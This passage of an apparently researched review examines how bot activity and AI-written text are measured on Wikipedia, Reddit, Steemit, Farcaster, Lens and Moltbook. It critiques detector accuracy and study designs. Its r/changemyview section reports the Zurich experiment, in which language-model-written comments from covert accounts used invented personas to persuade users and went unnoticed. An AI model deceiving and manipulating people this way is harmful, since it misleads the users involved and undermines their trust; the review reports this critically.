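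Researchers could work out what the reverts meant from Wikipedia's edit summaries, bot approval records and discussions. Most automated replies on social media have no such records, so even a perfect bot detector would not show whether two bots were arguing, promoting each other or doing a job that somebody wanted done.

### The original authors' later accounts

The original paper already contained some of these qualifications. Tsvetkova and colleagues reported that most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between languages, that it was a small part of bots' activity, and that it had probably ended with the move to Wikidata.

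The 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, which Yasseri also co-wrote, came closest to a reply. Citing the replication, they accepted that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict" and are either routine maintenance or reflect conflicts between the bots' owners. They still maintained that bots' interactions are more reciprocal than people's.

*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024) returned to the original interpretation later that year without citing the replication. The chapter attributes reverts between bots to conflicting guidelines and instructions. It also repeats that the Portuguese rate was seven times the German one, although the original paper noted that this difference disappeared after adjusting for how much the bots edited. The replication's evidence is stronger because Geiger and Halfaker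 examined what the bots were doing, while the original study inferred conflict from the pattern of reverts.

### AI-written articles

People can add AI-written text to Wikipedia from ordinary accounts, which have no bot flag, so researchers have to use text detectors to find it. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff tested English articles created in August 2024 with GPTZero and Binoculars. They set each detector's threshold to flag only 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of the new articles.

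If a detector with a specificity of 0.99 flags 5% of articles, the true share is 4.5% if its sensitivity is 0.90 and 8.2% if it is 0.50. The 5% estimate covers only articles created in one month, not all of Wikipedia, and reflects the chatbots and editing habits of 2024.

A 2026 audit, *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, used a broader measure and flagged 13.3% of 889 articles in many languages as created with Wikipedia's translation tool, created by a bot or edited mostly by bots. The share was 41.5% in Swahili but 7% or less in most European languages. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 estimate, because people often correct translations by hand and many bots don't use language models. The audit identified bots only by usernames ending in "bot" and included far more articles from five languages than from the others.

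Since August 2025, editors of English Wikipedia have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week or so of discussion. In March 2026, the community banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia. These rules affect later measurements because a count of surviving articles misses any AI-written ones that administrators have already deleted, and the ban gives editors a reason to hide chatbot use.

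## Reddit: known bots and machine-written comments

Ordinary users have labeled many of Reddit's bots, whereas Wikipedia's bots have official labels. Reddit consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, whose names start with "r/". Users open threads with submissions, reply with comments, and upvote or downvote both. Many bots work openly, such as u/Roboragi, which supplies information about anime. Users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to say whether a bot's comment was helpful, and two websites have collected these replies to rank the accounts.

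### Bots that users have labelled

In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) identified 3,389 bots by selecting every account with at least ten such votes. This minimum should exclude most people who were once called a bot as a joke or an insult. The researchers then retrieved the bots' submissions and comments from an archive.

They sorted the bots into 18 types using 23 features, including the time between posts, the number of subreddits, the vocabulary and the topics. Some types specialise in a subject, such as gaming or politics, and others in a task, such as moderation. The types overlap a good deal, and the sorting scored 0.245 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups. The number 18 is therefore more a convenient choice than a finding about how many kinds of bot exist.

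The number of active bots peaked during the pandemic and started to fall at the beginning of 2022. Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge outside programs for access, so that decision can't have started the decline. It did have a visible effect later, when bots' submissions jumped just before the charges began on 1 July 2023 and then fell almost to zero for a time.

Most of the study leaves out AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, which has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015, an average of roughly 150,000 a day. AutoModerator is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the study combined. With its comments included, the decline in bot comments disappears, even though Reddit has fewer labelled bots than in 2021.

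Votes work well for finding bots that people recognise and like. A covert bot gets onto the list only if ten people recognise it and say so, and its owner may delete the account before that happens. Sun and colleagues therefore described their bots as mainly long-lived, active and benevolent. They also warned that the decline doesn't show that automation has decreased, since language models may have made bots harder to recognise. The correction formula for detectors can't fix such a list, because the list's sensitivity may be close to 1 for popular helper bots and close to 0 for covert accounts, and nobody knows how many of each there are.

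### How often known bots could have met

Sun and colleagues also mapped which bots posted in the same places. For bots *i* and *j*, they calculated the strength of the link in a given year as

wᵢⱼ = sum over all subreddits *s* of min(nᵢₛ, nⱼₛ)

where nᵢₛ is the number of posts that bot *i* made in subreddit *s*. Suppose bot A posts 1,000 times in r/technology and 10 times in r/funny, while bot B posts 50 times in r/technology and 400 times in r/funny. The link between them is 50 + 10 = 60.

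An encounter needs one post from each bot, so B's 50 posts in r/technology allow at most 50 separate pairs there, however often A posts. The result is an upper limit, and the true number of encounters could be zero because the two bots may have posted in different threads months apart.

The limit applies to pairs of posts, not to replies, which can be more numerous. If two bots take turns in one thread until each has posted five times, the formula gives 5, but the thread contains nine replies between them. Most of the bots formed one large, tightly connected cluster on these maps, but bots that answer keywords or commands all over the site would form such a cluster even if they never interacted.

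The study has no bot-to-bot share to compare with the 2% from Catalonia because it did not count direct replies between bots. The researchers did collect the post that each bot's comment answered, so they or others could count such replies for labelled bots.

### Communities built for bots

In a few subreddits, bots replied to each other by design. The best known is r/SubSimulatorGPT2, where the posters were copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The bots' makers trained each copy on posts from a particular subreddit so that it imitated that subreddit's users.

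These bots were especially active in late 2020 and early 2021. Sun and colleagues found four separate GPT-2 communities on their map for 2021. In r/SubSimulatorGPT2, r/SubSimGPT2Interactive and r/CoopandPabloPlayHouse, the bots simulated Reddit users talking about everyday subjects, while r/CoopandPabloArtHouse showcased the technology. By 2024 these communities had largely dissolved, except for r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, which had grown and also involved human users.

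Nobody needed a detector to identify these exchanges, and any visitor could know that bots had written them. Moltbook later applied a similar idea to a whole site of AI agents. On Reddit, the bots' conversations stayed in their own subreddit, so a sample of r/politics would have missed them, while a sample that included r/SubSimulatorGPT2 would have greatly overstated the share of Reddit that was bots answering bots.

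### AI-written comments in 51 communities

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for AI-written text, regardless of who posted it. They chose 51 popular subreddits by hand and collected 38.1 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which checks whether a text is close to a peak of a language model's probabilities. To limit false alarms, they tested only comments of at least 250 tokens (about 190 words) and flagged only those to which the detector gave a probability of machine authorship of at least 0.99.

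The length filter left 9.0 million comments, 24% of the total. It removed the quick answers, jokes and thanks that fill most threads, along with any bot that writes only short replies. The flagged share among long comments is higher than the share among all comments if people mainly use chatbots for long comments, and lower if spammers mainly post short AI-written replies.

The table compares each type of community's share of the long comments with its share of the flagged ones, and gives the highest share any single community reached in a month.

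| Type of community | Share of long comments | Share of flagged comments | Highest monthly share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.33% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.69% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.28% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.46% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 3.13% (r/funny, May 2023) |

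La Cava and colleagues' totals don't fit well with their conclusion that AI-written text was more common in technical and support communities and least common in discussion communities. The detector flagged long comments in support communities at about half the average rate, and those in discussion communities at 1.3 times the average. High peaks in some support communities may have given a different impression.

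Some of those peaks may be based on very few comments, since some communities had no long comments in certain months. One flagged comment in 13 would give a share of 7.69%, and one in 32 would give 3.13%, although larger counts could produce the same percentages.

The paper gives no overall percentage, but its figures imply one below 1%. The detector never flagged more than 1.28% of a discussion community's comments in any month. It flagged comments in these communities at 1.3 times the average rate for all 51 communities, so that average must have been under 1%. The data on users suggest a still lower figure. About 2% of active users posted flagged comments, which typically made up around a fifth of what they wrote. If these users posted as often as everyone else, that comes to 0.4% of all comments.

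These users don't look much like bots. The detector should flag most long comments from an account that a language model runs on its own, though it may miss many of them. Having a fifth of long comments flagged is more typical of a person who sometimes asks a chatbot for help, or whose own style sometimes triggers the detector.

All these figures depend on the threshold. When La Cava and colleagues lowered it from 0.99 to 0.95, the estimated prevalence doubled. They also had no labelled Reddit comments to measure error rates with. At a specificity of 0.99, false alarms alone would produce an overall share of 1%.

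Flags were most concentrated in the months after ChatGPT's release, which is some evidence that they aren't all false. But La Cava and colleagues date the first measurable rise to November 2022, and ChatGPT was released on November 30. If the rise was in November's comments, ChatGPT can explain very little of it.

### Votes for flagged comments

To measure how readers responded, La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of flagged and unflagged comments. They made 102 comparisons, one for each subreddit and month with at least 50 comments of each kind. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of unflagged comments, the same size as the flagged set, and tested each one against the flagged comments for a difference in scores. They counted a difference only if more than half of the tests were statistically significant.

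They reported such a difference in 26 of the 102 cases, though their breakdown by subreddit adds up to 24. Flagged comments scored higher in every case except r/worldnews in June 2023. Ten cases came from r/relationship_advice, where the average effect was 0.28. Without ties, this would mean a randomly chosen flagged comment outscored a randomly chosen unflagged one 64% of the time.

Most of the comparisons showed no consistent difference, and the others have possible explanations besides a preference for AI-written text. Flagged comments in discussion communities averaged 419 words, compared with 253 for the rest, and longer comments may attract more votes. The researchers didn't match comments by topic or author popularity. Results for submissions were more mixed. Flagged submissions scored lower in eight of the 14 significant comparisons, including all four for r/CryptoCurrency.

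### Did teenagers adopt AI early?

The highest share in the study, 8.46% in r/teenagers, came less than three months after ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues called the community's members early adopters and suggested that teenagers are curious about new technology, quickly learn about it from each other, and find it easy to use.

But the detector was already flagging comments in r/teenagers in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT existed. It must have flagged at least 50 long comments that month, because the months with significant differences in votes ran from April 2022 to May 2023 and each comparison required at least 50 flagged comments. The early examples the researchers read were repetitive, of very low quality and often without punctuation, and they attributed them to older text-generating software.

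It seems at least as likely that teenagers pasted the same phrase over and over. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again, so repetition can make human text look machine-written. Compression gives a rough measure of repetition, because repetitive text shrinks more. In the identity communities, which include r/teenagers, flagged submissions compressed by a factor of 10 on average, compared with 3.5 for unflagged ones. Flagged submissions in information-seeking communities, where ordinary chatbot answers are more likely, also compressed by a factor of about 3.5. A few extremely repetitive posts probably raised the average of 10, but a chatbot is unlikely to have written those posts.

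False alarms can also vary between groups of writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector built to recognise GPT-2 on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, but the difference is a reason not to assume a detector has the same specificity in every community.

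The flagged share from before ChatGPT can serve as a rough false-alarm rate. If it was 4% in r/teenagers, and the detector's sensitivity was 0.90, the peak would correspond to a true share of

(0.0846 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 5.2%

The 4% is only an illustration, and a craze for repetitive comments in February 2023 would lower the answer further. Some teenagers surely tried ChatGPT on Reddit that winter, but the 8.46% mixes their comments with an unknown number of false alarms, so it does not measure the rate of adoption. False alarms may also distort the comparison of votes, since seven of the 24 cases in the breakdown came from r/teenagers.

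### Other estimates for Reddit

An earlier study, a 2024 paper by Zhen Sun and others cited by La Cava and colleagues, found a higher overall share. It applied a trained classifier to 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-written. Eleven of those 31 months came before ChatGPT's release. If almost none of the posts from those 11 months were AI-written, and the number of posts was the same each month, the share afterwards must have averaged about 3.9%.

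The 2.5% is at least two and a half times the share implied by La Cava and colleagues' data. Their stricter threshold could explain much of the gap, since a small change in the threshold doubled their result. False positives could also contribute, since a classifier with a specificity of 0.975 would flag 2.5% of posts even if humans wrote all of them. Both estimates are compatible with a true share of at most a few per cent for 2022 to 2024, if the detectors didn't miss most of the AI-written text.

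*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that GPT-4o was the only language model whose comments Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect. Long comments are easier to classify, so the problem may be smaller in La Cava and colleagues' data. Still, a flat line after 2023 could mean that people had switched to models the detector misses.

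The same study compared communities where people seek information with a control group. After ChatGPT's release, AI-written comments in the informational communities fell by 5.7% relative to the controls (uncertainty range 0.7% to 11.2%). This counts against the idea that chatbots spread fastest where people ask factual questions. The high share that La Cava and colleagues found in such communities may partly reflect a formal, explanatory style that people there already used. But the comparison can't detect a rise that affected both groups equally, so it doesn't show that AI-written comments are rare.

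### The covert accounts on r/changemyview

In one case, the people who ran a set of covert accounts later disclosed them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to argue with users of r/changemyview. In this community of almost 4 million, people post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

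1. A language model discarded posts that couldn't be answered without knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Some replies used only the post. Others also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The rest came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.
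3. The software generated 16 candidate replies, and another model chose a winner in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes.

Language models wrote all the text, but a person reviewed every comment, so these were hybrid accounts rather than bots. Between 9% and 18% of the replies received deltas, depending on the kind of reply, compared with 3% of human comments.

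The experiment covered 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed the 478 that had not since been deleted. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted a larger number of comments, 1,532 by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads, in an archive that moderators released with Reddit's permission. The archive covers five subreddits, so some of the extra comments may have been outside the main experiment.

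According to the researchers, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written these comments. Some readers may have suspected it without saying so, and the researchers' result was more striking if nobody had noticed. But the community's moderators didn't notice either, and learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. If nobody suspected the accounts, none would have collected ten "bad bot" votes, and a list like Sun and colleagues' would have missed all 34 accounts.

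Reddit itself did better, having removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) for breaking its terms of service by the time the CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, told the community about the experiment on 26 April. The other 13 were still active. This is a rare measurement of how many covert accounts a platform catches, but it may not reflect AI detection, because the moderators didn't say which terms the accounts had broken. One team's accounts are also a poor guide to those of spammers or governments.

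These accounts averaged about 46 comments each in four months, so their posting speed would hardly have given them away. Their style was more distinctive. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources, whereas earlier research had found that most human counter-arguments on the site made no claim to authority. The comparison is only approximate, because a language model did the labelling and the human comments came from other datasets. It still suggests that a detector could find patterns across an account's comments that readers miss in any single one.

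The comments described invented experiences. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Reddit suspended all the accounts, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

Some members of the community also asked how the researchers knew that the people they were persuading were human. The question seems reasonable given La Cava and colleagues' data. In the third quarter of 2024, just before the experiment, their detector flagged 3.45% of long submissions in r/changemyview as AI-written. At that rate, about 37 of the 1,061 posts would have been AI-written, though a person could still have posted each one and read the reply.

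### Reddit's checks on who is human

After the experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the company would need to know whether its users were human and would use outside services to find out, as Social Media Today reported. Reddit released a detailed plan on 25 March 2026. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that under the plan, permitted automated accounts get an "App" label, Reddit keeps deleting spam and bots, and some accounts have to show that a person runs them. The labels were due to appear on profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

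Most Reddit users will never have to prove they are human. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* reports that Reddit asks for verification only when signals from an account suggest automation. Users can then verify with, for example, a passkey, which is a login method tied to their device. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) adds that posting speed is one of the signals and that Reddit's policies allow people to write posts with AI.

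The labels should make declared bots easier to count, without depending on votes. Verification may make covert bots more expensive to run, but it won't reduce the amount of AI-written text that people post. A passkey shows that somebody controls an account, but not who or what writes its comments. The Zurich researchers could have passed such a check, and their accounts probably posted too slowly to trigger one.

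Reddit has also published counts of what it removes. It takes down about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*. It stops about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (July 2026), and cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026).

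Like X's suspension figures, these counts don't show what share of accounts are bots. For every spam post or comment it stops, Reddit cancels about 80 votes and removes four bot accounts. Many of the bots it catches may vote without writing anything, or Reddit may remove them before they post. But people can cast inauthentic votes too, and the figures may use different definitions.

Some of the spam may target other machines. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that Reddit is among the sources that AI chatbots cite most often. A company that plants a favourable comment there could reach people who ask a chatbot for advice and never open Reddit. If one model wrote such a comment and another quoted it, a count of bot-to-bot replies on Reddit would not include the exchange.

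## Steemit, Farcaster and Lens: social sites that pay for activity

On Steemit, a blogging site launched in 2016, votes decide who receives newly created cryptocurrency, and voters keep part of it, so people can make money by automating both posts and votes. Steemit stores its activity on a blockchain, a public ledger that is copied across many computers and hard to alter. Researchers can therefore see every vote and payment, but they still have to work out which accounts are bots. Two newer networks, Lens and Farcaster, also tie their accounts to blockchains.

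### How a Steemit vote becomes money

Steemit never formally published the details of its rewards, so Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked them out from the site's source code. In 2018, the system worked like this:

1. A user locks up some STEEM, the site's currency, as a stake. Withdrawing it takes 13 weeks.
2. The stake determines how much the user's votes weigh. A full-strength vote uses about 2% of the user's voting power, and 20% returns each day, so a user can keep casting about ten such votes a day.
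3. A post collects votes for seven days. It then receives a share of a common pool, about 53,800 STEEM a day in August 2018, in proportion to the total weight of its votes.
4. The author gets 75% of the post's reward, and the voters share the other 25%.

The voters don't share their part equally. Each one receives

0.25 × post's reward × (√(b + v) − √b) / √T × min(t / 30, 1)

Here v is the weight of the vote, b is the total weight of the votes before it, T is the final weight of all votes on the post, and t is the number of minutes between the post and the vote. If a post gets two equally heavy votes, both after the first half hour, the earlier voter gets 71% of the voters' share and the later one 29%. But a vote after 15 minutes earns half of what it otherwise would, and the author gets the other half.

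Software can time votes much more precisely than a person can. Li and Palanisamy found peaks in voting weight six seconds after posts appeared and at 1,803 seconds, just after the 30-minute penalty ended. Hardly anyone could read a blog post in six seconds, so many of those early votes were probably automatic.

The rules also made selling votes profitable. Suppose a bot's vote brings 10 STEEM to a post that nobody else votes for. The author pays the bot 6 STEEM for the vote, and the bot rents its stake from a large stakeholder for 7 STEEM.

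| Participant | Receives | Pays | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 7.5 from the pool | 6 to the bot | 1.5 |
| Bot's owner | 2.5 from the pool, 6 from the author | 7 to the stakeholder | 1.5 |
| Stakeholder | 7 in rent | Nothing | 7 |

The stakeholder would earn at most 2.5 STEEM by using the same voting weight on other people's posts. Voting for their own posts could earn all 10, but they would have to write something and risk other users downvoting it. Everyone in the table gains because the 10 STEEM come from a pool that other authors would have shared. An author might even buy votes at a loss, since the posts with the heaviest votes appear on the front page.

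### The market in votes

To find out how common such deals were, Li and Palanisamy analysed 539 million operations, such as posts, votes and payments, by 1.12 million users from March 2016 to August 2018. Buyers used the message attached to a payment to tell the bot which post to vote for. The researchers looked for payments whose message contained only a link to one of the sender's recent posts, then checked whether the recipient voted for that post within seven days of its publication.

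Of 18.2 million payments, 5.0 million (27.7%) carried such a message, and 2.9 million (16.2%) led to the matching vote. The busiest recipient made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million. It averaged at least 127 trades a day, which would be hard to keep up by hand. Many of the suspected bots also had names containing words such as "boost" or "upvote". The method would miss votes paid for in Bitcoin and could include people who voted by hand for a fee.

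The 16% is a share of payments, not of votes or rewards. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018, so the 2.9 million votes bought over 30 months were a small part of the total. But bought votes carried much more weight than most. *24 hrs analysis of Bid-Bot usage in Steemit*, by the Steemit user FireDream (2018), studied 19 of 99 listed vote-selling bots, which accounted for about 95% of the list's voting value. In one day in May 2018, these 19 bots cast 3,297 votes for 2,225 posts and directed 11,302 STEEM to them, about 23% of that day's reward pool. If users cast as many votes that day as on an average day in August, the bots directed about 23% of the rewards with about 0.5% of the votes.

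The bots borrowed much of this voting weight. Steemit users can delegate their stake, which lends its voting weight to another account while they keep ownership. Li and Palanisamy found that large stakeholders delegated stake to the 30 highest-earning suspected bots, which regularly paid them in return. The largest delegator earned more than $1.5 million this way. The same user ran the most successful of the site's "witnesses", the elected accounts that add new entries to the ledger.

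### Bots that write and bots that downvote

The vote sellers' customers could be people promoting their own writing. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) instead looked for bots among the accounts that write posts and replies, in *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*. Using data from February to December 2019, two annotators labelled 984 accounts that had written at least 40 posts or replies. They classed 325 as bots, mainly for filling in the same template at least ten times in a row. One template was "You got a [n]% upvote from [account]", an automated reply announcing a vote.

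Their detector lists the words an account uses most often and measures how much each post or reply differs from that list. The differences vary little for a bot that only changes the names and numbers in a template. The detector combines this measure with payment records and features from earlier work on Twitter and Facebook. One version, a random forest like Botometer's, classified 92.7% of the accounts correctly. The reported precision (84.8%) and recall (92.3%) match that accuracy only if the two were swapped. If so, the detector's sensitivity was about 85% and its specificity about 96.5%.

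Bots made up 33% of the labelled accounts, but that isn't their share of all Steemit accounts, because the sample left out everyone who rarely wrote. The detector is accurate partly because it relies on repetitive text, as the labels do. Both could miss a bot that used a language model to write something new each time.

Steemit users can also downvote a post, which lowers its reward. Downvoting earns them nothing and uses up voting power. In *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) studied downvotes from April 2016 to March 2020. They treated an account as a suspected bot if its name consisted of a word and a number, such as "cheetah01". Suspected bots were about 2.6% of all downvoters but 14.07% of active downvoters, defined as those with more than 100 downvotes. About 3.55% of all downvoters were active. If these averages are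 comparable, roughly one in five suspected bots was active, compared with one in 32 other downvoters.

A name is weak evidence of automation, since this rule would flag a person called "maria84" and miss a bot without a number in its name. Sun and colleagues also found that about 9% of downvotes were between accounts that had downvoted each other, and suggested that some were retaliation. That figure includes people as well as bots, so it doesn't measure conflict between machines.

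None of these studies shows how often machines rewarded machine-made posts. Li and Palanisamy and FireDream identified accounts that sold votes, but not whether software had written the posts they voted for. Kim and colleagues identified automated authors but did not examine who voted for them. The downvoting study covers only automated votes, and its method for finding them is the least reliable. If a posting bot bought votes from a voting bot, one program's posts would earn money from another's votes, and the rewards gave people a reason to set this up. Researchers could look for such cases by running a posting-bot detector on the accounts whose posts received the 2.9 million matched votes.

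### What a public ledger records

The records needed for that test already exist. *SteemOps* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2021) organises 904 million Steemit operations up to November 2019 into a dataset. It includes 508.5 million votes, 92.1 million posts and replies, and 52.6 million payments. Each vote's record includes the account names of the voter and the author, an identifier for the post, the vote's weight and the block number. A block is a batch of entries, and one is added every three seconds. Each reply's record includes its author and the post or reply it answers.

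Researchers can therefore reconstruct complete threads, which is almost impossible with a small sample of tweets. They can also see who lent stake to whom and match payments with votes. If they had reliable labels for which accounts are bots, they could count bot-to-bot replies and votes directly and compare the counts with those expected under random mixing.

The ledger doesn't include those labels. Every operation needs a digital signature, which proves that it was approved with the account's secret key. A person can sign a vote by pressing a button, or give the key to a program that signs thousands, and the entries look the same. Kim and colleagues note that the blockchain doesn't store logins or page views, so researchers can't check whether a voter opened the post.

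You can't tell from an account name or a wallet (an address that holds cryptocurrency) how many accounts one person owns. Payments between accounts can suggest a common owner, but people also pay friends and sellers. Multiple accounts run by one person are called sybils, and they aren't always bots, since someone can run dozens by hand. bleu, a group developing a sybil detector for Farcaster, said its main difficulty was getting reliable labels. It asked users to report suspected sybils, partly to find the ones that people ran by hand.

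### Early bots on Lens

Lens represents profiles and follows as tokens on the Polygon blockchain. Tide's *A deep dive into the first month of Lens Protocol* (2022) looked for bots among Lens's first 28,000 or so profiles. After repeated spot checks, Tide concluded that profiles whose names ended in eight digits were very likely to be fake. Nearly 2,000 profiles, almost 7% of the total, had such names.

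Tide called 7% a lower bound because the rule would miss bots with other names. That is reasonable if the spot checks were right about nearly all the profiles with eight digits, but Tide gave no error rate. These profiles were less active than the rest, so they contributed little to the spam that users saw.

Tide counted heavy posters separately and found 20 accounts that averaged more than 30 publications a day. These accounts were 0.08% of profiles but wrote 13% of posts. In its summary, Tide puts the bots' share of activity at 8% and doesn't explain the difference. A very active person or a hybrid account could also publish 30 times a day, so neither figure is a firm minimum for automated posts.

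### Farcaster opens to everyone

Farcaster works much like Twitter, but anyone can build an app for it. DL News' *Bots are invading a16z-backed crypto hit Farcaster* reported that the network dropped its invitation requirement on 29 January 2024 and let people join for $5. Within weeks, users complained of bots. The evidence was mostly their own impressions. One early user described "a mix of bot activity and just low-quality engagement".

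Posts and replies on Farcaster, which it calls "casts", peaked at more than 1.5 million a day in spring 2024. By 10 June, they had dropped below 700,000 a day, and likes and other reactions had fallen from 5.4 million a day to 1.4 million, according to The Block's *Farcaster caught falling after huge spike in daily activity* (2024). The number of people or bots posting stayed high, at over 47,500. The Block reported "a large exodus of bots". A few very active bots leaving would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary users posting less.

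Farcaster's record is less permanent than Steemit's. *Behind Farcaster* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that only accounts and a few other rarely changed records are on a blockchain. Posts, replies and likes are signed messages that independent servers copy from one another. Users rent storage by the year, and the servers delete the messages of anyone who stops paying. By the end of March 2025, 29% of users had no storage left.

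Two studies by overlapping teams found very different totals. Ye and colleagues counted 240.9 million casts in March 2025, while Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, counted 165.0 million a month later. The first study merged messages that its servers had collected since October 2024, so it may have kept some that had disappeared by the time of the second. Any percentage for Farcaster therefore depends on how and when researchers collected the data. The number of users is also uncertain. The Defiant's *How Many Users Does Farcaster Actually Have?* contrasts a public dashboard showing 55,000 daily users with data from Farcaster's API that suggested perhaps a tenth as many.

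### More posts, but not better ones

In the data collected by Yang and colleagues, 128.3 million casts, or 78%, were replies. Some of these replies were part of a payment system rather than a conversation. Users could reward a post's author with a token called DEGEN by replying with a message such as "100 $DEGEN". The scheme's organisers counted these nominations every month and paid the authors.

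Farcaster users can earn money in several ways. They tip each other, outside developers hand out their own tokens, and Farcaster itself has paid between $1 and $300 a week in USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. Three-quarters of recipients got the $1 minimum. An account cost as little as $2 a year, so a bot that qualified could recover its fee in two weeks. Farcaster kept its scoring formula secret to make this harder. The developers of another token, MOXIE, published a formula that gave points for posting and replying, which a program can easily do.

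Yang and colleagues estimated the rewards' effects by matching recipients with similar users who received nothing and comparing the two groups over the four weeks before and after the first reward. Four of the eight combinations of token and payment method increased the number of posts. A fifth, MOXIE's points scheme, also seemed to, but its recipients and the comparison group were already diverging before the first reward. Only two of the eight increased the likes that recipients received, and none increased reposts of their work.

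The study also reports about 13 more posts a week for each additional DEGEN reward from the monthly scheme. This seems to be a misreading of the regression, which uses the logarithm of the number of rewards. If the logarithm is natural, users who received twice as many rewards as others increased their posting by about nine more posts a week than those others did.

Likes and reposts are also a doubtful measure of quality on a site with bots. In February 2025, the crypto investigator ZachXBT complained that bots were producing large numbers of both. *ZachXBT Spam Analysis* (2025), by Warpcast, Farcaster's main app at the time, examined one account that ZachXBT had reported and found many posts and reactions in a short period. The reward study did not separate bots from people, so bots may have produced some of the extra posts and some of the likes.

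The study did identify bots in one case, where two of them sent 92.4% of the tips in a token called HIGHER, or roughly 54,000 payments. They paid tiny amounts to users who replied to posts or entered lotteries, and 80% of recipients earned less than five cents in total. The researchers didn't determine how many of the recipients were also bots.

### Spam labels and the missing reply count

Warpcast published spam labels for Farcaster accounts in January 2025. A user called Pichi reproduced the totals in *The Unwritten Rules of Warpcast* (2025):

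| Label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be spammy | 236,865 | 49% |
| Might be spammy | 200,705 | 42% |
| Unlikely to be spammy | 44,054 | 9% |

Pichi concluded that 91% of active users had a spam label, but nearly half of these were in the uncertain middle group. Warpcast defined spam as deliberately sending other users notifications that annoy them and benefit the sender. It gave generic replies written by language models as one example, but added that many bots were not spammy and many humans were, so the labels are not a count of bots. Pichi advised non-native English speakers not to correct their posts with ChatGPT, because readers might take them for bots and ignore them.

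Both people and software appear to have replied to Pichi's own article. Readers sent tips by writing amounts such as "25 $degen", and a program apparently responded with short messages giving the tipper's remaining allowance. One reply described its author as an AI.

There appears to be no published estimate of the share of Farcaster replies that bots write, or the share that are bots replying to bots. The 78% figure covers replies from all accounts, and the account-level spam labels don't identify which accounts are automated. Steemit and Lens have no such estimate either. Researchers could start by taking a random sample of the 128.3 million Farcaster replies that Yang and colleagues collected and labeling both accounts in each exchange as automated or not, since each reply identifies its author and the post it answers.

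## Moltbook: a site built for AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a copy of Reddit on which only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while people watch. It resembles r/SubSimulatorGPT2 but lets anyone connect an agent. If everyone obeyed the rule, every reply would be from one bot to another, and researchers could study these exchanges without first having to detect which posts were machine-written. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that the rule holds, describing a site with "no human users in the interaction loop". Other researchers doubted this within days of the launch.

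Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's files and online accounts. The owner describes the agent's character in a text file, and a scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. The agent then works through a checklist from Moltbook, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives the interval as four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 30 minutes, and reports that Moltbook changed its instructions six times in its first 40 days.

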